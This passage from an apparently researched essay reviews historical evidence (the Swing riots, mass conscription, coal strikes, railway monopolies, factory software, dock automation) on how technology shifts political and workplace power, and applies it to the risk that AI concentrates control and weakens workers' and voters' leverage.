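Retired people do no paid work, yet politicians in most democracies are wary of cutting their pensions. Retired people have influence because they vote, and a citizen who loses a job to AI can still vote. If most people lost their jobs, they would be a majority of the electorate and could vote to tax the owners of AI heavily. This is a strong objection to the idea that people lose their say as soon as nobody needs their work.

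The objection depends on governments obeying election results. A president who loses an election but refuses to leave needs soldiers to guard the palace and officials to keep collecting taxes. If enough of them refuse to do so, the president has to go. Retired people benefit from this even though few of them are soldiers or officials. If AI systems did those jobs and took orders only from the president, the result of the election might not matter.

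Automating shops and factories therefore threatens people's political power less than automating the army, the police and the administration. Either could happen first. A country might automate most private work but keep human officers and judges, in which case votes could still decide how to share the wealth. Another might automate its security forces while most people still had jobs. Its citizens could still strike, but they would have much less protection against a government that ignored an election.

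*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a slower way for voters to lose power. Elections continue, and politicians still make decisions but rely on AI to advise them, write laws and explain what existing laws mean. Voters can remove politicians without changing much about how the country is run. Companies that profit from AI could also use their money to influence politicians and public opinion, which would make it harder for voters to agree on a remedy.

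The LessWrong reader who criticised the Norway example also doubted that society would ever reach this stage. He argued that an AI able to do every job would be dangerous in more direct ways, and that Drago and Laine seem to assume progress stops just before that point. But governments and companies could need far fewer people well before AI can do every job, and the strike calculation shows that people's leverage shrinks as fewer of them are needed.

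Handing work to AI need not be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that people may keep the right to decide, the ability to replace an AI system and institutions that can change the arrangement. They would be permanently disempowered only if they lost every realistic way to recover their influence. A government that lets AI run its benefits office can take the work back while it still has experienced staff and a contract it can cancel. After twenty years without such staff, it would still have the legal right to take the work back but might have nobody who knew how to run the office.

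## How earlier technologies shifted political power

English farm labourers in the early nineteenth century earned up to half of their winter income by threshing, which meant beating grain with a flail to loosen it from the husks. From about 1810, more and more farmers bought threshing machines. Horses turned many of them, and a worker with a horse-driven machine could thresh about five times as much as by hand. The labourers had no vote, and they could not put pressure on farmers by refusing to work in winter, when farmers had little work for them. In August 1830 they began breaking the machines and burning haystacks. More than 3,000 incidents followed across 45 counties, and many farmers received threatening letters signed with the name of an invented avenger, Captain Swing.

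### Did machines cause the Swing riots?

Labourers had reasons to riot in 1830 besides threshing machines. The harvest had been poor, and landowners had enclosed much of the common land where labourers used to keep a cow or a few sheep. To find out how much the machines mattered, Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, searched nearly 119,000 issues of 60 regional newspapers for the words "threshing machine". They found 549 advertisements, which either offered a farm with a machine or came from makers listing their customers. They added machines recorded in official farming surveys, then compared the locations of machines and riots across 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 26.1 percent in parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6 percent in the others.

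This comparison could mislead, because farmers who expected trouble may have decided not to buy a machine. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil, which farmers could not choose. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and wheat was hard to grow on England's heavy clay, so parishes with heavy soil had fewer machines. The calculation has three steps:

- A parish with only heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines than a similar parish with none.
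- It also had 0.218 fewer riots.
- If soil affected riots only through machines, each recorded machine caused 0.218 ÷ 0.034 ≈ 6.4 riots.

Before 1830, parishes with heavy soil had about as much unrest as others, as well as similar population density and a similar share of people working on farms. This makes it more likely that the machines explain the later difference in unrest.

The estimate of 6.4 riots per recorded machine is too large to take literally. The average parish had 0.062 recorded machines, so the estimate implies that machines caused about 0.4 riots per parish, when only 0.31 took place. The margin of error runs from roughly 3 to 9.5, and the lower end is more believable. Newspaper advertisements also missed most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but advertisements had mentioned a machine in only 36 of them, so each recorded machine probably stands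 for several real ones. There is good evidence that machines led to riots, but the number of riots each one caused is very uncertain.

Machines caused less unrest where labourers could find other work. Caprettini and Voth divided the parishes into halves by distance from the nearest of 15 manufacturing centres. In the nearer half, the link between machines and riots was only about a third as strong. They treat this as suggestive, because the soil method does not work well with half the data and parishes near towns may have differed in other ways. But the result fits the contrast between American carriage-makers and Southern tenants. The link was also stronger where landowners had enclosed more land, probably because labourers there had little to live on besides their wages.

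The riots did not win the labourers any political power. Soldiers put them down, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

### Who gained from the Reform Act of 1832

The riots may have helped other people get the vote. At most 3 percent of the English population could vote in 1830, and in many places a rich patron effectively chose the member of parliament. The Whigs, one of the two main parties, wanted to give the vote to more property owners, and the Tories opposed this. In March 1831 the House of Commons approved the Whigs' reform bill by 302 votes to 301. The prime minister, Earl Grey, needed a larger majority and asked the king for an election, which became in effect a referendum on reform.

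Most of the riots took place between the elections of 1830 and 1831, and most constituencies were small market towns surrounded by farmland. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, used this timing and geography to test whether nearby violence made voters and patrons more willing to accept reform. They counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. After allowing for earlier election results and local conditions, they found that each extra riot was associated with a rise of 0.47 percentage points in the share of seats won by the Whigs and their Radical allies.

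The average constituency had 9.5 riots nearby, which would account for about 4.5 points of the 13.7-point rise in the reformers' share (from 42.9 to 56.6 percent), or about a third. Aidt and Franck say about half, which is more than these figures give. Some of their other methods give estimates of the riots' effect that are two to five times as large.

Two checks support the idea that voters reacted to violence they had seen for themselves. Riots between 50 and 75 kilometres away had no clear effect on the result. Places that later had many riots also did not vote differently from other places in 1830, before the riots began. If they had favoured reform all along, their votes would probably have differed then too.

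A later study by the same economists, *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize* (Aidt and Franck, 2019), examined how members of parliament voted in March 1831. It found that violence in towns had some influence and violence in the countryside had none, while peaceful campaigning and mass support for reform were important. This result and the earlier one could both be right, since voters in a market town had seen burning haystacks and many members of parliament had not. But if fear of the labourers had been the main reason for reform, it should have affected the members too, many of whom owned land. The riots were probably one of several causes.

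The Reform Act raised the English electorate from 2 or 3 percent of the population to between 4 and 6 percent. In towns it gave the vote to householders with property worth at least £10 a year, and in the counties to tenants who paid at least £50 a year in rent. It also took seats from nearly empty boroughs and gave them to the growing industrial cities. Most farm labourers did not get the vote until 1884.

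Acemoglu and Robinson's model only partly explains the 1832 reform, because in the model the people who threaten a revolution get the vote. In England, labourers made the threat but middle-class property owners benefited, which suggests that a government may not reward the people who threaten it. Voters and patrons may have hoped that a limited reform would stop radical politicians from uniting with the poor. Aidt, Leon and colleagues, in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, report that credible threats also led to reform elsewhere in nineteenth-century Europe and later in Africa.

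### Railways and mass armies

Governments had a stronger reason to reward poor men when they needed them as soldiers. Before the railways, food limited the size of armies. Wagons could not carry enough to feed hundreds of thousands of soldiers for long, so armies took food from nearby farms and had to move on when it ran out. Trains could keep bringing food, ammunition and more men, and the telegraph let generals command much larger forces.

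In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) collected figures on the wartime armies of 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000.

| Century | Average army | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

France made the first major military use of railways in 1859. Onorato and colleagues compared each of 13 countries with its own past and found that wartime armies were about 2 million men larger after that year and included an extra 2.1 percent of the population. Each additional 1,000 kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers, or a little over 30,000 after controlling for population, wealth, literacy and democracy. The study found no clear increase after 1789, although many historians trace mass armies to the French Revolution.

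Onorato and colleagues cite research showing that governments expecting war usually took over existing railways and did not build more track than others. This is evidence against the possibility that countries built more railways because they already wanted large armies. But their own results change considerably when both world wars are left out, so the figures are better evidence that railways made armies of millions possible than that railways led countries to raise them.

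Such large armies needed men from every class. Conscription existed long before the railways, but in most countries richer men could avoid it, often by paying someone else to serve. By Onorato and colleagues' definition, conscription became universal in Austria in 1868, in Russia in 1874 and in Britain in 1916.

### What conscripts got in return

Mass conscription gave people a powerful argument for taxing the rich. If the state could take a poor family's sons, it could also take part of a rich family's fortune. *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) used inheritance tax records from 1816 to 2000 to test this explanation against the more familiar one, that the poor voted for higher taxes once they were able to. It compared tax changes in countries that went through mass mobilisation, or extended the vote, with those in countries that did not. It found very strong evidence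 that mass mobilisation raised inheritance taxes and little evidence that extending the vote did.

Their later book reaches a similar conclusion about other taxes on the rich. According to New Rambler Review's *Taxation as Compensation*, they argue that war made such taxes popular because people saw them as compensation for an unequal sacrifice. However, Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, studied up to 18 countries and found that mass warfare raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent it.

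In many countries, most men could vote for decades before governments taxed large inheritances heavily. This weakens the hope that people who lose their jobs to AI could simply vote to tax its owners. But inheritance tax is only one way to share wealth, and voters may have cared more about schools or pensions.

War also helped extend the vote. Britain gave it to almost all adult men in 1918, after conscripting many who could not vote. Hicks (2013), in *War and the political zeitgeist*, found that twentieth-century countries that fought external wars were more than twice as likely to give women the vote afterwards. An exchange of military service for votes cannot explain this, because hardly any countries conscripted women. Governments may have been rewarding women's work in wartime factories and hospitals, or war may have changed people's ideas about who belonged to the nation.

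The need for mass armies did not last. Onorato and colleagues found that wartime armies were over a million men smaller after 1970, which they attribute to missiles and other weapons that accurately hit distant targets. This part of their evidence is weaker, because the great powers have fought few wars since then and nuclear weapons also changed how they fight. The likely political effect, according to Canadians for Tax Fairness's summary of Scheve and Stasavage's book, is that the wartime argument for taxing the rich no longer persuades now that wars involve far fewer people.

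The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, partly because it was drafting 18-year-olds for the war in Vietnam. It ended the draft in 1973, but 18-year-olds still have the vote. High taxes on the rich were easier to reverse. The top rate of federal income tax fell from 70 percent in 1980 to 28 percent in 1988. The end of the draft was at most one reason for that cut. Still, the contrast suggests that a right to vote can outlast the need that helped create it, while a tax needs continuing support.

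### Coal miners, oil workers and strikes

Coal gave workers a way to put pressure on governments in peacetime. In *Carbon Democracy* (2011), the political theorist Timothy Mitchell argues that how coal was mined and transported made industrial countries easy to disrupt. Miners worked in small groups underground, where managers could seldom watch them. Trains carried the coal along a few main lines to factories, ports and power stations, so a strike by miners or railway workers could stop much of an economy within weeks. Between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners went on strike about three times as often as workers in major industries generally. Mitchell thinks European and American workers used this power to win votes, unions and welfare programmes.

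Oil needed fewer workers than coal, and they worked above ground where managers could see them. It moved through pipelines with pumping stations instead of on trains with crews. Tankers could change course at sea if a strike closed a port, whereas a coal train had to follow the track. After the Second World War, the United States spent part of its Marshall Plan aid on oil for Western Europe. Mitchell argues that one purpose was to weaken the coal miners and their unions.

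British history fits much of this account. In the winter of 1973–74, action by miners forced the government to put industry on a three-day week, and Prime Minister Edward Heath called an election and lost. By the time the miners went on strike again in 1984, Margaret Thatcher's government had built up large stocks of coal at power stations, and during the strike the stations burned much more oil than usual. The miners stayed out for almost a year and went back without an agreement. They were as willing to strike as before, but the country could now manage without them for much longer.

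Critics object that Mitchell attributes too much to the fuel. The Soviet Union and Imperial Germany relied on coal without becoming democracies, and British miners lost their long dispute of 1926 even though other unions held a general strike to support them. Oil workers can also bring down a government. In the autumn of 1978, strikes by a few tens of thousands of oil workers cut Iran's oil production by about three quarters. Exports had stopped by the end of the year, and the Shah left the country in January. The historian Peyman Jafari has used these strikes to challenge the idea that oil leaves workers without political power.

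Mitchell describes strikes by oil workers, including some in Iraq and Saudi Arabia that the authorities suppressed, and he does not think coal produced democracy by itself. The Iranian case is still a problem for a strong version of his claim, because Iran's government depended on oil for most of its income, so a small workforce could cut off its money as well as its fuel.

Andersen and Ross's finding about the 1970s suggests that, in oil-producing countries, government control of the profits matters more than how few workers the industry needs. That would be another limit on Mitchell's argument, which is stronger for countries that switched from their own coal to imported oil.

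In *Who Revolts?* (2019), the political scientists Sirianne Dahlum, Carl Henrik Knutsen and Tore Wig collected data on the social background of people in opposition movements around the world between 1900 and 2006. Countries were more likely to become democratic after movements led mainly by industrial workers or the urban middle class than after other movements or no movement. The link was clearer for industrial workers. The researchers argue that these workers had a reason to want democracy and the means to press for it, since they could organise through unions and stop production.

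This fits the English case, where labourers scattered across thousands of villages rioted without winning the vote. The pattern does not prove that factory workers caused democracy, because countries with many of them also had larger cities, more schools and more newspapers, all of which may have helped. Workers may also be readier to join a movement that already looks likely to succeed. But the pattern matters for the argument about concentrated control, because AI and robots could reduce employers' need for both industrial workers and the urban middle class.

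### How American railway owners gained influence

Railways let European governments raise mass armies, and in the United States they made a small number of businessmen very powerful. Many farmers in the western states had only one line that could take their crops to market, so they had to pay what the company charged. Companies could also make land valuable or worthless by deciding where to put the track and the stations.

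Railway owners used their wealth to influence the government. According to an interview on the journalist Derek Thompson's website, the railway companies created modern political lobbying. They did favours for politicians, bankers and businessmen, whom they called their "friends", and expected favours in return. The companies also borrowed and built too much, and their failures set off most of the financial crashes of the late nineteenth century.

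Those crashes left ownership more concentrated, because financiers such as J. P. Morgan reorganised and combined bankrupt lines. By the early 1900s, seven financial groups controlled two thirds of the country's track, according to *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* by Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton University.

In the Pullman strike of 1894, railway workers halted much of the rail traffic west of Chicago. President Grover Cleveland sent in federal troops, and the strike collapsed. Others needed the strikers' work, but that was not enough, because the government was willing to use force on the companies' behalf and its soldiers obeyed.

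Farmers and merchants, many of whom could vote, had more success. In the 1870s several states passed laws limiting what railways could charge. The Supreme Court ruled in 1886 that states could not regulate journeys across their borders. In 1887 Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act, which required "reasonable and just" rates and set up a commission to enforce them, but court decisions soon left the commission with little power. Congress did not clearly authorise it to set maximum rates until 1906. The 1906 law also restricted the free travel passes that companies had given to politicians and stopped railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves.

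Kshirsagar describes three limits that eventually kept railway owners from taking most of the wealth their lines created:

- They charged by weight and distance, so a farmer whose land produced more valuable crops kept the extra profit.
- They could see how much a farm shipped but not how much money it made, so they could not easily pick out the best businesses and compete with them.
- Farming required different skills and equipment from running trains, and regulators blocked many attempts by railways to expand into other industries.

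Regulation therefore restored much of the public's bargaining power over prices but did less to spread ownership. Voters regained some political power separately, through the secret ballot, votes on individual laws and newspaper investigations of corruption. All of this took decades. The commission could not set freight rates until 33 years after the crash of 1873 began.

### The railway comparison in 2026

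In November 2026 Ethan Zuckerman used this history as a warning about AI in *AI's railroad to corruption*, an article in the magazine Prospect. He cites an estimate by an economist at Columbia University that spending on American data centres for AI will reach $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or 3.63 percent of national output a year. Railway building took 2.24 percent a year between 1870 and 1890. Zuckerman expects the spending on AI to concentrate wealth and political power, because only very rich companies can afford to train the most capable models. He also thinks AI companies will have a hidden influence over people's choices as more people use AI to find information.

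The cost of an industry is by itself a weak guide to its political power. The $10.3 trillion figure is also a forecast, and companies may spend much less. Zuckerman's point about who can afford to compete is more useful. In the 2000s, a student could start an internet company with very little money, but training a leading AI model costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that if spending on AI turns out to be a mistake, a crash like those in the railway industry could let dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. The telephone and cable industries are a more recent example. According to Brookings' *Governing the AI transition*, Congress let these companies into each other's markets in 1996, hoping to increase competition. Several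 new telephone companies went bankrupt after the dot-com crash, and by the mid-2000s a handful of large carriers owned most of the broadband network.

Kshirsagar thinks a crash in AI could leave the public with less than the railway crashes did. Track laid in the 1880s was still useful in the 1920s, whoever owned it by then. He estimates that AI chips last only one to three years, so a new company could not buy a bankrupt competitor's equipment cheaply and use it for decades.

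He also doubts that the three limits on railway owners apply to AI companies. No regulator caps their prices. They can tell which customers' products are becoming popular from how much those customers use their models. Many also already sell products that compete with their customers' products, such as office software.

Kshirsagar's argument about prices also depends on customers having no good alternative, as was true of many farmers with a single railway line. AI companies usually charge by the amount of text a model processes, much as railways charged by weight. If customers can switch to another model, they will not pay much more than the service costs to provide, and owners cannot take most of the gain. Kshirsagar accepts that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could supply such an alternative.

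### Which side could manage without the other

The table sorts the cases by whether the technology gave more people a say or fewer.

| Technology | Who needed whom | Effect on political power |
|---|---|---|
| Railways in war | Governments needed millions of soldiers | Widened: heavier taxes on the rich and, in many countries, more voters |
| Coal | Industry needed miners and train crews | Widened, where workers could organise |
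| Threshing machines | Farmers needed fewer labourers in winter | Narrowed for labourers, though property owners later gained the vote |
| Oil in place of coal | Industry needed fewer workers to supply its fuel | Narrowed in countries that had relied on coal |
| Guided missiles | Governments needed fewer soldiers | Probably narrowed, though people kept the vote |
| American railways | Farmers needed the railway companies | Narrowed, until voters won regulation |

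In these cases, power shifted to the side that could manage longer without the other. A general in 1916 could not fight for a month without conscripts, but a farmer with a threshing machine could easily get through a winter without most of his labourers. Railways shifted power in both directions, because they made governments depend on ordinary men as soldiers and made ordinary farmers depend on a few companies.

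Being needed did not always give people enough power, as the Pullman strikers found when the government sent troops. People also had to be able to organise, and those in power had to be unable or unwilling to stop them by force. People still had some power when a company could hold out longer than they could. American farmers could not do without the railways, but they used their votes to change the terms on which the railways served them. The railway companies also still needed the farmers' crops to fill their trains, and the government that regulated the railways still needed people to staff its offices and army.

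## How technology shifts decisions inside firms

Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2013), in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, use nurses and ambassadors to separate two effects of computers on who makes decisions. Easier access to information lets people lower in an organisation decide more for themselves, while easier communication moves decisions to the top. Nurses have gained authority over the past century because computers let them diagnose many complaints that once required a doctor. A century ago, an ambassador in a distant capital could make decisions about war and peace because asking for instructions took too long. Ambassadors can now reach their ministers within minutes, and they make few major decisions.

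Every firm chooses between training a worker to deal with a problem and having the worker ask a manager each time. Training is cheaper for common problems, so managers deal with the rare ones. Suppose it costs $500 a year to keep a machine operator trained to fix one kind of fault, and each question to a manager costs $20 in time. Training is then cheaper for any fault that occurs more than 25 times a year. The table shows what happens to an operator who faces four kinds of fault, which occur 60, 40, 20 and 5 times a year (all the numbers are invented).

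| Costs | Faults the operator fixes alone | Questions to the manager each year |
|---|---|---|
| Training $500, question $20 | The two most common | 25 |
| Training $500, question $10 | The most common | 65 |
| Training $250, question $20 | The three most common | 5 |

When a messaging system halves the time it takes to ask a manager a question, operators leave more decisions to the manager. A searchable manual that halves the cost of training lets operators decide more for themselves. If each operator then asks 5 questions instead of 25, a manager can oversee five times as many people.

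AI could shift decisions either down to employees or up to managers. A model that gives a junior employee a specialist's answer lets the employee decide more, as the nurse's computer did. A model that summarises everyone's work for the chief executive lets the executive decide more, as the ambassador's telephone did for those at home. AI can also do the task itself, which may leave the employee with nothing to decide. Where decisions end up matters for the argument about concentrated control because managers who depend on their employees' judgement have to leave them some say, even when the owners hold all the formal control rights.

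### Evidence from factories

Bloom and colleagues tested the theory on about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. In the summer of 2006, interviewers telephoned plant managers and asked how much they could invest without approval from headquarters, and who really made decisions about hiring, new products and marketing. They also asked whether managers or workers set the pace of work and divided up tasks. Workers had the main say over pace and tasks in only 11 or 12 percent of cases.

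The researchers then matched the answers to records of each firm's software. Enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems, which put a company's orders, stocks and machine failures into one database, give plant managers easier access to information. Design and manufacturing software does the same for workers. Internal computer networks, or intranets, make communication easier.

The results mostly fitted the theory. Plant managers had about 0.19 standard deviations more autonomy in firms with ERP and about 0.19 less in firms with an intranet, after allowing for size, skills, industry and country. In firms with design and manufacturing software, workers had more autonomy and managers oversaw more people. Workers also had less autonomy in firms with an intranet, but that result was too uncertain to rely on.

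These effects are fairly small. If 60 percent more firms adopted ERP, plant managers' average autonomy would rise by about 0.04 standard deviations. Bloom and colleagues call this substantial because the share of graduates would have to rise by 38 percent to have the same effect. This comparison may only show that having more graduates makes little difference to plant managers' autonomy.

Firms that already trusted their plant managers may also have been readier to buy ERP. To account for this, the researchers used each firm's distance from Walldorf, the German town where SAP, the leading ERP company, is based. Firms nearby were more likely to have the software, for reasons that probably had nothing to do with how much they trusted their managers. The researchers again found that ERP increased autonomy, but the estimates were nine or ten times as large and very imprecise, so the direction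 of the effect is easier to believe than its size. ERP and intranets tend to appear in the same firms, so it is hard to think of a hidden trait that would explain their opposite effects.

A larger American study, *Predictive analytics and centralization of authority* (Labro, Lang and Omartian, 2023), found that another kind of information technology took authority away from plant managers. It used census data on more than 25,000 factories to examine predictive analytics, which is software that uses past data to forecast such things as demand or machine faults. Factories that used more of this software left fewer decisions to local managers and spent less on managers' pay, and headquarters had more control over what data the factories gathered.

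The Kenan Institute's *Increased Use of Predictive Analytics Is Re-Shaping the Factory Floor* describes an earlier version of the study, which used data from 2010 and 2015. Predictive analytics let headquarters forecast sales and staffing needs without the plant manager's local knowledge, so headquarters took over more decisions on prices, advertising, hiring and pay. Bonuses and promotions came to depend more on measured results, and underperforming managers were more likely to lose their posts. The number of shop-floor workers hardly changed, but more of them worked part-time or irregular hours.

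The two studies are compatible if the effect depends on who finds information easier to get. ERP gave plant managers information about the rest of the business, whereas predictive analytics gave headquarters information that only people at the plant had known. However, the analytics study cannot rule out that companies bought analytics because they already wanted to centralise. Labro describes the result as a choice, since headquarters could have used the data to support local decisions but generally used them to make the decisions itself.

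### Why General Electric gave up on recording machinists

Managers can also choose between technologies based on how much control each would give them. In *Forces of Production*, a history first published in 1984, Noble (2011) argues that they did this with machine tools, the lathes and milling machines that cut metal parts.

In January 1946, General Electric workers across the United States went on strike for another $2 a day. About 15,000 of them were in Schenectady, New York, where many residents supported them. In March the company agreed to a raise of 18.5 cents an hour. Lemuel Boulware, who took charge of its labour relations, reportedly told managers that employees had come to believe "they had control in their hands", and said this must never happen again.

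Later that year, two young engineers at the Schenectady works, Lowell Holmes and Lawrence Peaslee, began developing an automatic control that they called record-playback. It worked in three steps:

1. A machinist made the first part by hand, or someone guided a stylus around a model of it.
2. A magnetic tape recorded the movements.
3. The machine played back the tape and repeated the movements for every further copy.

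By 1947 the record-playback system could reproduce movements to within a thousandth of an inch. Its rival was numerical control, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was developing for the US Air Force. In that system, a programmer in an office worked from a drawing of the part and wrote the instructions as numbers. Both systems could run a machine automatically, but record-playback needed a skilled machinist for each new part.

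Several General Electric engineers later told Noble that leaving control with the machinist had counted against record-playback. Earl Troup said the machinist set the machine's speed and output, and asked why managers shouldn't have that control. Orrin Livingston recalled that managers liked numerical control because they could write down what they wanted without having to "get your hands dirty, or argue". Bethlehem Steel had already asked General Electric for an automatic grinding machine, complaining that its operators would finish only a fixed number of steel rolls a day. General Electric stopped promoting record-playback after 1949, when it accepted an order for numerical control equipment worth several million dollars.

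Noble reports many other reasons for the decision. Record-playback added small errors in both recording and playback, and aircraft makers wanted extreme accuracy. It could not cut shapes too complicated for a person to cut. Its roughly two hundred electronic tubes alarmed factory managers, and General Electric offered it to companies that built machine tools, so the small workshops that might have wanted it never heard of it. Record-playback would not have protected most machinists either. Holmes's boss called it a "multiplier for the few outstanding machinists", because lower-paid workers could run the machines once an expert had made the tape.

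Noble's book had a polarised reception, according to the Society for the History of Technology. Critics preferred an economic explanation, which B. Kuttner, who ran a company in the industry, set out in a 1984 letter to The New York Review of Books. He wrote that skilled handwork was still profitable for fewer than about 50 copies of a part, and that a special-purpose machine was worth buying for more than about 2,000. Numerical control was the practical choice for quantities in between, which most small workshops produced. Kuttner added that he had never seen it succeed without an experienced machinist in charge.

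He also said that about 90 percent of numerically controlled machines were in small workshops. James Fallows, who had reviewed the book, replied by citing a 1983 survey that found 60 percent of them in plants with more than 100 employees. But those plants also had 60 percent of all machine tools, so large and small plants were by then using numerical control at about the same rate. That supports Kuttner's view that firms of every size found it useful.

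The economic explanation works less well for the early years. Numerical control was at first so expensive that companies used it only when the Air Force subsidised it, so cost cannot explain why it received development money and record-playback did not. Military requirements and managers' wish for control explain that better. The size of orders explains why small workshops bought the machines once they became cheaper. The technology also allowed different divisions of authority. According to course notes on Noble's article *Social Choice in Machine Design*, Norwegian laws on workers' rights required collaboration when firms introduced computer-controlled machine tools.

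### The 1960 agreement on the West Coast docks

Holmes and his colleagues never told the machinists' union about record-playback. Longshoremen on the West Coast, who loaded and unloaded ships, had more influence over new machinery because they could stop the ports. Their union had won rules that limited the size of loads, set the number of men in a gang and sometimes made employers pay for handling the same cargo twice.

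The union gave up much of this in the *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), its contract with the Pacific Maritime Association, which represented the employers. Employers could now use labour-saving machines and no longer had to hire men they did not need. When they introduced a new method, they had to discuss the size of the gang with the union, but if the two sides disagreed, the employers could impose their own number until an arbitrator ruled. Longshoremen kept the exclusive right to do the work on the docks, and they could still object if the new methods put too heavy a load on any individual.

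In return, the employers agreed to put $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, for a total of $29 million. The fund guaranteed longshoremen a certain weekly pay if machines reduced their hours, but not if a decline in trade did. It also paid for other benefits, including pensions for men who retired early. Only men who were already fully registered were eligible, and if the money ran short, everyone's benefits would shrink in proportion.

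Employers were paying partly for the union's promise not to use its power to close the ports. If longshoremen stopped work in breach of the agreement, employers could cut what they paid by up to $13,650 a day, roughly one day's share of the $5 million.

FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* explains why the union's leaders agreed. They believed they could only delay the machines and would eventually face a showdown. They had few allies in other unions, and their members were pressing for pensions and health benefits. They therefore sold their work rules while the employers still needed to buy them. The logic is much like that of Acemoglu and Robinson's model, except that the longshoremen used their leverage to get money and gave up part of their say in how the work was done.

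FoundSF estimates that the agreement saved the industry about $200 million between 1960 and 1966. The fund was worth about a seventh of that, though longshoremen also got wage increases. A later assessment in Air Freight News found that the union had fewer members but that nobody had been laid off and earnings had risen. If so, the workforce shrank because men retired and the ports recruited fewer replacements. People who would otherwise have become longshoremen probably lost the most, and they had no part in the negotiations.

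Automation is still under discussion at these ports. In a letter about work at a Los Angeles terminal, the Pacific Maritime Association (2019) pointed out that more recent contracts with the union had also allowed it.

### Who decides how staff use AI

Many employees were using AI before their employers had decided what to do about it. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) reports on an MIT study of more than 20 companies in healthcare, retail, finance and manufacturing. Many companies at first blocked ChatGPT on their networks, fearing staff would give away confidential data, then set up groups to work out how to use it. Employers now choose which systems to introduce, but employees have a good deal of freedom in how they use them day to day. Columbia SIPA (2026) also found that instructions came from the top while workers used AI informally, often without clear guidance.

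The most consistent change in the MIT study was that professional and technical workers did less of the work themselves and spent more time supervising AI. Some customer service staff, for example, stopped talking to customers and oversaw a bot's conversations with them. Such jobs can be good or bad. Nuclear power station operators, who also supervise automated systems, tend to have interesting, well-paid work, while people who watch over factory machines often earn less. Some of the new AI supervisors investigate difficult problems, and others spend the day checking text that a model has written.

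Armstrong and Shah found no consistent effect on the skills workers needed, and conclude that employers have considerable choice over what these jobs become. The most successful projects often relied on advice from people who knew the work well, which gives those people some influence while a company is still setting up its systems. But the study covered companies willing to let researchers in, and Google helped pay for it, so other workplaces may give staff less freedom.

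Employees who supervise AI have real authority only if they can tell when it is wrong and are free to overrule it. In an August 2026 position paper, described in EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026), Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that people may pay less attention when an AI agent keeps asking them to approve its actions. They add that long use of automation may weaken the skills needed to supervise it. Both effects are plausible, but the paper does not measure them.

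Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) is more optimistic, saying that people have more room to direct work and make decisions as AI agents do more of it. Microsoft sells AI agents. All 20,000 workers in its survey also used AI already, so the report says little about people whose employers have used AI to reduce their discretion.

### A company that ordered twice the output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a target of doubling their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The measure was the number of pull requests each engineer completed in a month. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues normally review before the company accepts it. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April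 2026.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The email itself had little direct effect. A developer's output rose by about 12 percent when they started using AI and then kept growing with use. After controlling for anything that affected the whole company in the same month, He and colleagues estimate that AI raised output by 46 percent for a developer with the typical level of use in April 2026. The exact figure is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

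The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, even though a target like this gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. Working more days explained at most a fifth of the increase. The study did not measure how useful the extra code was. The company did not limit how much its developers could spend on AI tools, so most firms would probably gain less.

Senior management chose the target and the measure, and developers largely decided how to meet the target. About a fifth of the developers in the main analysis never took up the company's two AI coding tools. Developers elsewhere have had less choice. Shopify expects all its staff to use AI effectively, and Coinbase has fired engineers for not taking up AI coding tools.

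The change in authority came mainly in the checking. The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. The company's answer was to hand much of the reviewing to AI:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
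| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

During code review, developers can question a colleague's decision, insist on changes or learn how the program works. By the end of the study, AI had written about 90 percent of the pull requests and was also reviewing most of them. The share that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but that figure would miss faults that take longer to appear.

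AI made people's judgement the bottleneck at this company, which could have given reviewers more influence, but the company automated much of the review work within months. Owners have reason to automate the work of any small group that everything else depends on. The developers had no contract requiring a person to approve each change.

### What unions have won

Columbia SIPA reports that companies have been slower to turn AI spending into changes in how people work where regulation is heavy or staff belong to unions. That could be because unions resist the changes, but hospitals and other regulated workplaces also have legal reasons to move slowly. Union contracts show more directly what workers have been able to get.

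Dockworkers on the East and Gulf Coasts closed their ports for three days in October 2024. The contract they ratified in February 2025 raises wages by about 62 percent over six years and keeps a ban on fully automated equipment. Employers may add some semi-automated cranes if they also hire more dockworkers. Hollywood writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract that barred studios from requiring them to use AI or treating AI-written text as source material. Later that year, Las Vegas hotel workers threatened to strike and won advance notice of new technology, along with severance pay of $2,000 for each year of service if it eliminated their jobs.

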